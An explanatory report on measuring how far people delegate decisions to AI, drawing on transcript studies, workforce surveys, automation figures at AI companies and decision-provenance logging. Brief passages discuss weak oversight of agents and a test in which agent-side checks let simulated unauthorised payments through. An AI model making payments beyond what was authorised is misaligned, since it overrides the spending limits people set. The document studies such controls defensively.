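The index also shows that questions about autonomy need careful wording. Its designers first measured autonomy by asking women how far they acted for their own reasons, and how far they acted to avoid trouble or please others. Many women found these questions hard to follow, and later versions dropped them or replaced them with short stories about other women, asking each respondent how much she resembled the woman in the story.

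### Adaptation and the illusion of control

People judge how much control they have against what they are used to. An officer who once decided claims herself may feel powerless approving 20,000 a week, while a recruit who has only ever approved claims may see that as deciding them. As experienced staff retire, reported control could recover without any change in the job.

King, Murray and colleagues (2004) found a case of this in politics when they asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted out a party that had ruled for about 70 years. The researchers also described several imaginary people and asked everyone to rate them on the same scale. One had no clean water, could not vote, thought that nobody in government cared, and suffered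 in silence. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When the researchers adjusted the scale using these ratings, the ranking of the two countries reversed.

The same technique could correct for adaptation at work. Respondents would rate how much control two imaginary assessors have, one who chooses between payouts and one who confirms the payout proposed on screen, and then rate their own control. This works only if people see their own jobs clearly enough to compare them accurately with the examples.

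People may overestimate how much control they have, an error the psychologist Ellen Langer called the illusion of control. In a 1975 experiment, she sold one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers, letting some choose their ticket and handing one to the others. Those who had chosen wanted nearly $9 on average to sell their ticket back, while those who had been given one wanted about $2, though every ticket had the same chance of winning.

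A later experiment tested something closer to a sign-off. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) had people forecast students' test scores using a statistical model they knew was imperfect. People were much more willing to rely on the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and nearly as willing when they could adjust them by only 2 percentile points as when they could adjust them by 10. Assessors who can change each payout by up to 2% might therefore report high discretion in a survey, even though the software decides almost everything that matters to the customer.

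People can defend choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs, asked which face they found more attractive, and sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. In the rest, they often explained why they preferred the face they had turned down. Choosing between photographs of strangers is a low-stakes task, and a loan officer would probably notice if a large loan went to the wrong firm. But someone who approves hundreds of routine proposals a day has little reason to remember what she would have chosen without them.

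Answers about a particular event are harder to inflate than general impressions. An interviewer can ask an assessor what the system proposed the last time she disagreed with it, what she did, and what the customer received. If she can't recall ever disagreeing, the system may be very good, or she may have stopped checking its proposals. The interviewer can't tell which from her answer, but her employer's records might show how often she opened the file.

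## How much people now delegate to AI

AI companies keep transcripts of what people ask their systems to do, and researchers have started to use them, along with surveys, to measure how much people delegate. Transcripts don't depend on anyone's memory or sense of control, but most end with the system's reply, so they rarely show what the person did next.

### Informing, shaping and acting

*From Information to Delegation* (Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues, 2026) introduces a three-level scale for measuring how much authority people give chatbots over their finances. An AI system *informs* a decision when it supplies a fact or an explanation, such as how compound interest works. It *shapes* the decision when it compares options, analyses the person's circumstances or recommends something, such as one mortgage over another. It *acts* when it carries the decision out, for example by moving the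 money.

Automating a task is different from handing over a decision. When a firm uses AI to translate a contract, it automates the whole task but hands over few decisions, because the original text leaves few choices open. A manager who asks AI which of two factories to close, follows its answer and writes the closure notice herself has handed over the decision but automated very little. Measures of how much work AI does would count the translation but not the decision about the factory.

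On this scale, the AI system only shaped the manager's decision. But if she would have closed whichever factory it named, it had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. A system that acts can have much less authority than that. For example, it decides nothing when a customer tells it to transfer £500 to a friend, though it does make a choice if she asks it to invest her savings in the best option. Bilal and colleagues label these two requests differently but put both at the level of acting, so a rise in requests at that level would not by itself mean that people were deciding less.

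Many people seem to want AI to do much of the work but leave the decision to them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each judged nine hypothetical tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, such as travel, physical health and personal finance. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than health or professional ones. In their written answers, they often wanted AI to do a large part of the task while they stayed involved or kept the final say. The survey measured preferences, not actual delegation, and people who want the final say may still approve whatever the AI produces.

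### What people ask chatbots about money

Bilal and colleagues applied their scale to 1.5 million messages sent to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini by 2,499 people in the United States and 3,805 in India. A data company recruited these people and paid them for their chat histories. The participants were not typical of either country. In the American group, 58% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 29% of all American adults, and just over half lived in households earning under $50,000 a year. More than three-quarters of the Indian group were men.

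The researchers split long sessions into about 505,000 exchanges, each on a single topic. They trained one classifier to find the exchanges about money and another to label what the user wanted, with twelve possible labels such as retrieving a fact, comparing products or making a transaction. Eleven of the labels each belong to one of the three levels, and the twelfth covers requests to create something, such as an email to a lender.

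The first classifier correctly classified 96.5% of the exchanges in a test set. The second was much less reliable, with an F1 score of about 71 out of 100. This score falls when a classifier misses a correct label or adds a wrong one.

In the American exchanges about financial services, AI informed a decision in 63.5%, shaped one in 58.6% and acted in 0.3%. The Indian figures were 72.1%, 49.7% and 0.1%. Each country's percentages add up to more than 100% because one exchange can have several labels, as when someone asks for a savings rate and then how it compares with other banks' rates.

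The 58.6% is easy to overinterpret because the most common label at that level was solving a problem, such as a failed payment, a locked account or a suspected fraud, which appeared in 27.8% of American exchanges. Helping a customer recover a double charge influences what she does but hardly steers her finances. Comparing products or strategies appeared in 16.9% of exchanges, and looking for the best one in 14.4%. Nobody recorded whether people took the advice.

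The 0.3% figure is a rough estimate. It represents about 45 American exchanges, nearly all of them requests to follow definite instructions, mostly for budgeting and tracking spending. Real examples of acting were so rare that the researchers used a language model to write most of the acting examples in the classifier's training data, including 96% of those in which the user leaves the choice to the AI. A classifier trained this way could easily be wrong by a factor of two on such a small share. Even so, it is very unlikely that acting was common and went undetected.

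The bigger limitation is that all the messages are from August to October 2025. Few chatbots then had access to anyone's bank account, so the figure partly reflects what the products could do, not how much authority people were willing to give them. People's requests have since become more ambitious. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the share of users in its data who had asked for something that would take a person more than half an hour reached 80.6% in May 2026. Repeating the financial study today would show whether people have also started letting AI spend their money. Bilal and colleagues intended their figures as a baseline for such comparisons.

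A new study would still miss agents that work inside a bank's own app or run in the background without a conversation. Finding the decisions those agents make would require transaction records.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

The longest-running published series on delegation comes from Anthropic, which has analysed how people use its Claude models since early 2025. The first edition of its Economic Index divided conversations into *automation*, in which AI performs a task directly, and *augmentation*, in which it works on the task with a person. Axios reported in *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) that 57% of use was augmentation and 43% automation. Software work was the largest category, at 37.2% of queries.

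The categories "automation" and "augmentation" describe how people work with AI, but they can mislead readers about who decides. Translating a contract would count as automation. An hour-long discussion with Claude about whether to leave a job would probably count as augmentation, although it could influence the person's life far more. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios that the distinctions between fully delegating a task and going back and forth over it were "subtle and emerging".

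Results also depend on which product people use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reports that 77% of use by businesses that connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API) followed automation patterns. Some of this is inevitable, because if a retailer's software sends Claude a customer's complaint and publishes the reply, there may be nobody in the exchange for Claude to work with. Whether people decided anything depends on how the retailer set up the software, which the transcript doesn't show. In the chat product, automation was more common than augmentation in August 2025, but by November augmentation led by 52% to 45%.

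Anthropic (2026) came closer to measuring decisions in its January edition, which added a measure of how much autonomy people give Claude. The company measures this by having Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts. By mid-year, it was reporting autonomy for each kind of output on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Calculations and translations scored lowest because the request nearly determines the answer. Apps, games and presentations scored highest because making them requires choosing among many possible versions.

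The mid-2026 edition compares ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks, with Claude Code, its programming agent. Autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people left more of the work to the agent on the same tasks, and the rest because they used it for different tasks. When people produced a blog post or article, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

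Better models don't fully explain the gap, since autonomy was still 0.26 points higher in Claude Code among conversations that used the same mid-range model. This suggests that people delegate more partly because of how a product works, whether or not they have decided to trust AI more. A company could therefore change how much its customers delegate by changing its product's interface.

People can contribute more even as they delegate more. In conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations, Claude wrote about a third more per turn, and people took part in about 50% more turns. Autonomy scores don't measure this involvement or the stakes of a task. For example, Claude may have more freedom when designing a birthday game than when ranking two job candidates, although the ranking has higher stakes.

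In April 2026, Anthropic launched a survey and linked the answers of about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Users who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work, and felt that their skills were becoming more valuable.

That fits the idea that delegation gives people more control over their work, but there are other explanations. People whose careers are going well may be freer to experiment with AI, and anyone who lost a job because of AI has less reason to use Claude often. The sample left out people with fewer than five sessions in the period, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Optimism about pay is also weak evidence of who makes the decisions, and people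 can mistakenly feel in control.

### Work that used to go to colleagues

Surveys of the general workforce avoid some of this selection. In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed Americans from a panel that Ipsos recruits by sampling home addresses. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Of the ten common tasks in the survey, respondents reported this change most often for data analysis (7.1%).

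AI usually did only part of the work. Among people who design computer systems or software, 57% used AI for that task, but only 10% said AI did most or all of it. For each of the other nine tasks, fewer than 7% said so. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

The 20% figure describes a change in who receives delegated work. Suppose a marketing manager used to ask an analyst for a weekly sales report and now asks an AI system. She delegates as much as before, and may get closer to what she wants because she can ask for ten versions. But the analyst used to choose which figures to include and might have questioned the manager's plans. No person does that now unless the manager does it herself. Delegating to AI can therefore leave the delegator with as much control as before while other people lose some of theirs, and the survey records only the delegator's answer.

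Workers told Epoch AI that they used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, including 6% with no changes at all, and heavily reworked or redid 5%. A low rate of editing could mean that the output was good, that the instructions were clear, or that nobody read it closely. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. Adding "not" to a recommendation reverses it, but rewriting every paragraph in a friendlier tone may not change what is recommended.

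### The most automated workplaces with published figures

AI companies delegate much more of their work to AI than most employers do. Across the American workforce, AI assists about 6% of work hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, puts the share at more than 90% by November.

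OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds up the running time of all the agents in the company's research organisation and converts it into eight-hour workdays. Until June 2026, the total was smaller than the human staff's working time.

| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude, at Anthropic | Over 80% (May) | Over 90% (November) |
| Agent workdays per human workday, in OpenAI's research organisation | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 (November) |
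| AI research and development that Claude "leads", at Anthropic | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar ratio among Anthropic's own staff, with AI agents in interactive use logging six hours for every employee hour in August. The two companies count different things, so the figures don't show which delegates more.

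A ratio of this kind can rise greatly without agents taking over any choice of what to work on. Pistillo and colleagues describe how OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If all the agents ran throughout, they did the equivalent of 110,000 eight-hour days of work on one question. Pistillo and colleagues argue that such measures are already uninformative or soon will be, because agents are so fast and numerous that they will outweigh people on any count of activity.

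The scale of automation levels is more useful. Epoch AI developed it for AI research, and its six levels range from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Two levels matter most at present. At "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of the work under close human direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. At the next level, "AI leads", agents complete most of a task from a general request, and people supervise, correct and approve the work.

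In August, more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at one of these two levels or above. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the work the company measured and had full autonomy over none of it. Most work was therefore still done under close human direction, but the share done without it had grown from almost nothing in six months, and people no longer made most of the detailed decisions in that share. How much they still supervised it is uncertain, since Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity at these companies.

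A company-wide average can also hide where people have stopped taking part. Suppose a company has four research projects, each with 100 tasks, and AI leads 25% of the tasks. It could lead 25 tasks in each project, with people making the decisions in between, or all 100 tasks in one project, with people only supervising that project. The company would report 25% in both cases. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report levels for each kind of task and to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task. They also want to know how much computing power agents can use for experiments without asking anyone.

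People still set the overall direction. OpenAI writes that its staff choose research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. People also often steer the work itself. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output when OpenAI sorted it by type of work, but this is weak evidence that people do the planning, because a decision about what to study next may take one sentence while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines.

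People also face pressure to let AI set the direction of their work. Suppose a project needs ten days of programming and two days of human decisions. If agents cut the programming to one day, decisions grow from a sixth of the total time to two-thirds, and managers who want to go faster have little else to speed up. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement. In one Anthropic project, agents already designed every experiment, and people did little except set the direction.

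Other employers may not delegate work to AI in the same way. AI companies employ people who understand the systems unusually well, and a programmer can often find out within minutes whether code works, while a hospital or a housing developer may wait years to learn whether a decision was good.

### Who publishes the figures

AI companies have a commercial interest in these numbers. Reporting that Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code helps Anthropic sell Claude as a coding tool. But high figures also support the case for slowing down AI development, which Anthropic's chief executive has made publicly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* mentions this debate as a reason the public needs more information. A company might also understate its progress to avoid helping competitors or attracting regulators. Because companies have reasons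 both to overstate and to understate these numbers, readers can't simply assume that the true ones are lower.

Outside checks have been limited so far. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations, who could at least establish whether a task counted as "AI leads" because people had stopped directing it or because somebody changed the definition.

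The companies also depend on AI to analyse the data. Claude read the transcripts and estimated its own autonomy. An independent laboratory could have people label a random sample of the same conversations without seeing Claude's answers, then publish how often their labels differed from Claude's. Privacy makes this difficult, but volunteers could supply transcripts, as they did for Bilal and colleagues.

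### Programmers who write no code

Adoption figures rise both when AI helps people get more of what they want and when people lose control of what AI does. Better auditing would not make the figures distinguish between these cases, and Kulveit and colleagues left open the question of how to tell them apart.

Many programmers now delegate writing code to AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) from execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution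 decisions.

Suppose a session contains 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions. If the user makes 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, that is seven plus eight, or 15 out of 50. A headline that AI makes 70% of the decisions would be accurate, even though the user settled most of what the program was for. If AI also wrote every line, its share of the code would be 100%.

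A lawyer might use Claude Code to build a program that flags missing clauses in a folder of contracts. She can't write code, so she previously had to hire a programmer or do without. If she wanted the program to look for different clauses, she would ask for them and get a different program. By this report's definition, she directs the outcome, and she directs more than she could before. Such cases are common in Anthropic's data. Among sessions that produced code, 29% of those by people outside software occupations were verified successes, compared with 34% of those by people in software. A verified success means that the transcript contains firm evidence, such as passing tests, that the user achieved their goal.

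Knowledge of the problem made more difference. After adjusting for the kind of task and several other factors, Anthropic found that novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7% of everyone else. A typical expert prompt led Claude to take 12 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, while a typical novice prompt led to about five.

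A high number of actions per prompt can mean that an expert gave precise instructions or that the user left nearly everything to the agent, so it is not a reliable sign that a person is in command. The longest chains in the study, about 16 actions per prompt, came from sessions in which Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. The objection to adoption figures is correct, and it also applies to most measures of how long agents run or how much they produce.

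Separating planning from execution distinguishes the expert from the user who gave up the planning, but the classifier still gives every decision the same weight. If Claude's three planning decisions include what counts as finished, they may matter more than the user's seven. Execution decisions can matter too. A clinic manager who asks for an appointment system may not know that the agent had to choose how to store patients' records, and she can't direct a choice she doesn't know about. Researchers could weight decisions by how hard they would be to reverse, or ask users afterwards which ones they cared about most and check who had made those.

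Claude Code's interactive sessions also give a favourable picture of human direction because every one involves a person making a request. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which it says is a substantial share of activity and which may involve much less human planning. The study also didn't follow what happened after each session, so it can't show whether people used the lawyer's program or whether the program missed an important clause.

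Letting one person direct more of the work can leave another worse off, as in the sales analyst's case. The lawyer no longer needs a programmer, and Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical jobs have become a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring. Senior programmers may be affected later, as their skills weaken. Anthropic's earlier research on its own engineers found that they were getting much more done and taking on work outside their speciality, but some worried about losing technical skill or becoming less able to supervise Claude. An engineer who could no longer follow the code might still make 70% of the planning decisions, but she would have to ask Claude whether the program did what she had planned.

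## Logging who or what made each decision

Transcripts of AI use usually end before a decision takes effect. To capture what happens afterwards, a company could log each decision from the first request to the final payment. *Decision provenance* is a record of who or what proposed, shaped, approved and carried out a decision, and what information they used.

The term "decision provenance" comes from Singh, Cobbe and Norval's *Decision Provenance* (2018), which deals with systems where one organisation's data feeds another's automated decisions. If a faulty sensor spoils a forecast and another company's software acts on it, people at either company may struggle to trace the damage back to the sensor. Singh and colleagues proposed recording where data came from, what each system did with it, and which person or organisation was responsible. Regulators could use the records to investigate harm,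 and companies could use them to find faults. Software could also check the records while it runs, for example to keep someone's personal data out of an automated decision unless that person had agreed.

Singh and colleagues wanted to establish who must answer for a decision. A manager can be answerable for a decision she never looked at, so measuring human agency requires more than a record of who is answerable. The record also has to contain the alternatives she had.

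### What a full record contains

Suppose a bakery chain buys 20 electric delivery vans for $1 million. The table shows what a full record of the purchase might contain and how it would look in PROV, a general format for such records.

| Part of the record | Entry for the vans | Form in PROV |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The operations director asks for 20 electric vans by June, for at most $1 million | A plan, attributed to a person |
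| Options | An AI agent screens 140 offers and keeps three, giving a reason for each rejection | An activity by a software agent, which generates a shortlist |
| Recommendation | The agent ranks the cheapest offer first | An entity derived from the shortlist |
| Approval | The director reads all three offers and picks the second | An activity by a person, which uses the shortlist and generates an order |
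| Execution | A purchasing agent signs the contract and pays | An activity by a software agent, acting on the director's behalf |
| Information used | Dealers' prices, delivery routes and a forecast of battery life | Entities that the screening used |

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, defined the format in *PROV-DM* (2013). The format has three basic elements. An *entity* is a thing, such as a document, a van or an idea. An *activity* is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. The documentation for prov, a software library for writing these records, lists people, organisations and software as types of agent, so a company already has a standard way to record whether a human or a machine acted.

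Influence is harder to record. In PROV, an activity can use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint that never reaches the canvas. Similarly, if the director opened the agent's recommendation and ignored it, she used it in PROV's sense, but her order did not derive from it. Under the standard, whoever writes the record judges whether there was any influence.

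Companies can collect this information in two ways. With *disclosed* provenance, programmers write software that reports chosen events, so the record contains only what they thought to include. With *observed* provenance, the operating system or other infrastructure records all the data that passes through it, which misses less but can produce enormous records. Neither method captures what people were thinking. Singh and colleagues note that somebody would have to enter that by hand. A computer can record that a director had each offer open for four minutes, but not that she turned down the cheapest one because she distrusted the seller.

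### Person or algorithm in financial reports

Since January 2018, the transaction reports that financial firms in the EU send regulators have had to identify the person or algorithm responsible for each investment decision (field 57) and the one responsible for its execution (field 59). According to the rule's recitals, reproduced by Lexaris, supervisors need this information because either a person or an algorithm may be responsible for market abuse.

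Suppose a fund manager decides to buy 10,000 shares, and an algorithm splits the purchase into 400 small orders to avoid pushing up the price. The firm would name her in field 57 and the algorithm in field 59. The study of Claude Code sessions separates planning from execution in a similar way, but here the law requires the distinction.

The UK kept the rule after leaving the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority's version, *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, requires firms to give each algorithm its own identifier, use it consistently and never reuse it for another algorithm. A regulator could therefore follow one algorithm's trades for years. The *General organisational requirements* for algorithmic trading also require firms to keep their compliance staff in contact with the people responsible for each algorithm. The EU extended the requirement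 to identify the responsible person or algorithm to the records of crypto-asset service providers, in rules reproduced by Springlex (2025).

Regulators could use this data to calculate what share of investment decisions firms attribute to algorithms. No such figure seems to be published regularly. The nearest thing is a remark by ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, reports the remark.

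That remark doesn't mean that algorithms make most investment decisions. Under the definition in ESMA's briefing, available on the Dutch regulator AFM's website, trading is algorithmic if software determines any aspect of an order beyond where to send it, even if a human intervenes. All 400 of the fund manager's orders would count, although she chose the shares and the amount. Published figures on how often field 57 identifies a person and how often it identifies an algorithm would be much more informative.

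It would still have gaps. The field holds one name, so when several people decide, the firm uses its own criteria to name whoever took primary responsibility. The FCA text applies only when a firm trades for itself or has a client's permission to choose investments for them. According to Finance Magnates, firms enter the code NORE in the execution field when clients give the instructions, including where to trade. A customer who let an AI agent choose her shares would therefore look the same in these fields as one who chose them herself.

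Both regulators are now reducing what firms must report, but they have kept the distinction between people and algorithms. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) lists fields that supervisors should stop prioritising, such as the short-selling indicator, and fields 57 and 59 are not on the list. UK trading venues will get a new code, NPEX, in April 2028. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026), the code means that a natural person made the decision but the venue need not identify them. An economy-wide measure of human decisions would need little more than a record of whether a person made each one.

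### High-risk systems and agent payments

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

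These logs would help investigators find out why a system failed, but they would be a poor measure of who runs the economy. The Act's list is meant to protect individuals' safety and rights, so it covers software that prices health insurance but not software that decides where to build a factory. The Act also doesn't generally require logs to name the people involved in a decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where the logs must identify whoever verified the match.

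Payment systems for AI agents come closer to recording what people authorised. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses *mandates*, digitally signed statements of what a buyer has approved. If the buyer is present, she signs for the exact contents of the shopping cart. Otherwise she signs an instruction in advance, such as "buy two concert tickets for under $200 when they go on sale", and the agent completes the purchase. A separate payment mandate can show banks and card networks that an AI agent was involved and whether a human was present.

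Whether a buyer is present at a purchase is a poor measure of how much they directed it. One buyer may be present only to confirm a cart that her agent filled, while another may be asleep when his agent buys the tickets he asked for. The signed instruction is more useful because it shows how much the buyer left open. If 400 kinds of ticket were on sale, a buyer whose instruction allowed three made most of the choice, while one whose instruction allowed 390 left most of it to the agent. Analysts could calculate the share of tickets allowed from the instruction and the seller's catalogue without knowing the buyer's name.

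Ordinary payment records don't contain such instructions. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) examined payments made with x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services automatically. Of 1,700 recent transactions on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read, 1,193 were in the relevant payment format, with a median value of 10 cents. The ledger showed the paying and receiving addresses, the amount and whether the payment had gone through, but not who had authorised an agent to spend, what alternatives it had considered, whether a person had approved the payment or whether the seller had delivered anything. It also didn't prove that an AI agent had started the payment. For the bakery's purchase, such a ledger would contain most of the execution entry and almost nothing from the other entries.

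### The human share of decisions

If companies did keep full records, statisticians could combine them into an indicator for the whole economy:

human share = Σ *wᵢhᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*.

Here *hᵢ* is 1 if a person chose among real alternatives in decision *i* and 0 otherwise, and *wᵢ* is the weight of that decision. Alternatives are real if the person could have had any of them, could tell them apart, and would have got a meaningfully different result from each. Three offers of the same van at the same price would not qualify.

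Suppose that in one year AI agents make a million purchases of $50 each, and people approve ten contracts of $5 million each after comparing several bids. Returning a purchase costs $2, and cancelling a contract costs $2 million.

| Weight | AI purchases | Human-approved contracts | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001% |
| Value | $50 million | $50 million | 50% |
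| Cost of undoing them | $2 million | $20 million | 91% |

The three figures for the human share range from almost nothing to almost everything, and all are correct. Counting decisions exaggerates the role of AI because machines are good at making many small purchases. The x402 website reported 75.4 million payments in 30 days, but by Gong and colleagues' figures they totaled $24.2 million, less than the value of five contracts in the example. Negotiation may follow the same pattern. According to Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues' *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), companies such as PactumAI already sell firms like Walmart agents that automate negotiations with the many suppliers they each spend little with. These agents could quickly reduce the share of contracts that people negotiate, with a much smaller effect on the share of spending.

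Weighting decisions by the cost of undoing them gives more importance to choices that commit people for a long time. If each $50 purchase were a subscription to software that stored a business's customer records, and moving the records elsewhere cost $200, undoing the AI purchases would cost $200 million and the human share would fall to 9%. Small automated choices could then restrict what people can do later more than the large contracts do. But these costs are difficult to estimate, and a company has little reason to try until it wants to leave a supplier.

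Weighting decisions by value also has a drawback. In the example, ten executives' contracts count for as much as a million purchases. If those purchases were a million families' weekly shopping, a value-weighted index would fall by the same amount whether the families or the executives handed their decisions to agents, even though far more people would have stopped choosing in the first case. Publishing the number of different people who made decisions alongside the human share would show this difference.

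Many important decisions involve no purchase. A bank that refuses a loan, an airline that drops a route and a company that decides against a new factory may leave no payment to weigh. For loans, statisticians could use the amount the customer requested, but a factory that nobody formally proposed has no equally obvious figure.

Other possible weights include the number of people a decision affects, how long the effects last and how many later decisions depend on it. Hayek's objection to adding up unlike decisions applies to all of them, so statisticians should also publish separate figures for bank lending, hiring, purchasing and construction.

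### What counts as one decision

The indicator also depends on how analysts divide work into decisions. Suppose a board chooses one of several sites for a data centre and approves a $100 million budget for it. AI agents then spend the whole budget through 5,000 orders for land, cooling equipment and servers. The human share by value is 100% if analysts count only the board's approval, zero if they count only the orders, and 50% if they count both, in which case every dollar is counted twice.

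National accountants avoid a similar double-counting problem in GDP by leaving out intermediate goods. That solution would not work here, because the board and the agents made different choices about the same money. It would be better to report the levels separately, showing that people decided whether and where to build and software decided what to buy. Companies would need to apply the same levels every year, or reorganising their paperwork could look like a change in who was in charge.

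Trumpler and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy from logs of how it interacts with people and other systems on each task. Someone may delegate the task to the agent, the agent may consult someone for information or approval, or they may work on it together. Such logs can be kept continuously and don't rely on anyone's general impression. But the share of tasks that involve a person depends on how the agent divides the work. If it divides an order into 200 tasks and consults a manager on two of them, she is involved in 1% of tasks. If it divides the same order into ten tasks and asks her the same two questions, she is involved in 20%.

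A high autonomy score also doesn't mean that an agent performs well. When Trumpler and colleagues tested their method in a simulated beer supply chain, autonomy had only a weak relationship with costs. More autonomy helped companies near the start of the chain and harmed those nearer the customer. It is therefore hard to infer how much a company has delegated from its results. The finding is also evidence against the idea that involving people always puts firms at a disadvantage, but it is weak evidence about real competition because it comes from a simulated game.

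Standing instructions make it harder to tell who or what made a decision. When a hospital tells an agent to reorder gloves whenever stocks fall below 10,000 pairs, each new order carries out an earlier human decision. But after five years, the person who set the rule may have left, and the hospital may have changed how it uses gloves. Analysts could treat an instruction as a human decision for a fixed period, such as a year, after which someone would have to review it. A log that included the date and limits of every instruction would make this possible.

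Decisions are also harder to attribute when agents delegate to other agents. A finance director may give a budget to one agent, which hires a second to choose suppliers, which asks a third to negotiate. W3C defines delegation so that whoever delegates keeps some responsibility for the result. An analyst could therefore trace every purchase back to the director and conclude that a human was behind all of them. Asking who set the goal would lead to the same conclusion, because in Trumpler and colleagues' account, people own the goals at every level of autonomy. At the highest levels, however, the agent interprets the goal. A useful record would therefore include what each agent received and what it passed on. If the director asked for lower costs and the third agent ended a contract with a local supplier, analysts could then see where in the chain that choice arose.

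A person may also choose freely among options that software has selected for her. In the bakery's case, the director compared three vans, but the agent had already rejected 137 offers. If the log held only the final three, it would look as though she had made the whole choice. Deciding which options to consider can be as important as choosing among them, so the log needs to include the rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them, though it can't include options the agent never looked for.

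### False records, privacy and cost

Companies may have good reasons to put a person's name on a machine's decision. Singh and colleagues point out that EU data protection law allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects only on limited grounds. A lender can avoid this restriction if an employee takes part, so it has a reason to record an employee's involvement even if she didn't influence the decision. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to face strong incentives to delegate to AI "regardless of the spirit, or letter, of the law". Conversely, a trader suspected of manipulating a market might prefer the report to name an algorithm even if he made the decision himself.

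A log can name the wrong decision-maker by accident, because agents often work through their user's account. It may record "approved by J. Smith" when J. Smith's agent clicked the button. Companies could prevent this by giving every agent its own identity, as the trading rules already require for algorithms.

Companies could also have a separate program keep the logs instead of the AI agent. In the system that Gong and colleagues propose, the agent can only suggest a payment. A separate program with fixed rules checks the spending limit, the recipient and any human approval before it releases the money, and it writes the official record. In 36 made-up cases of unauthorised payment, this program stopped every one, while checks in the agent's own software let 20 through. The tests used no live AI model, so they show that the design works as intended but not how often it would fail in a real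 company. The program can confirm that an approval exists, but it can't check whether the person understood what she was approving.

The other party to a transaction can provide a further check. Under some EU rules, both sides of a derivatives trade report it, and authorities compare the two versions. If a manufacturer claimed that its buyers had negotiated a contract, the supplier's log might show that two agents settled the terms in four seconds. But neither side can see how the other reached its decisions. Checking both versions is also expensive. ESMA found that reconciling the reports cost firms more than submitting them.

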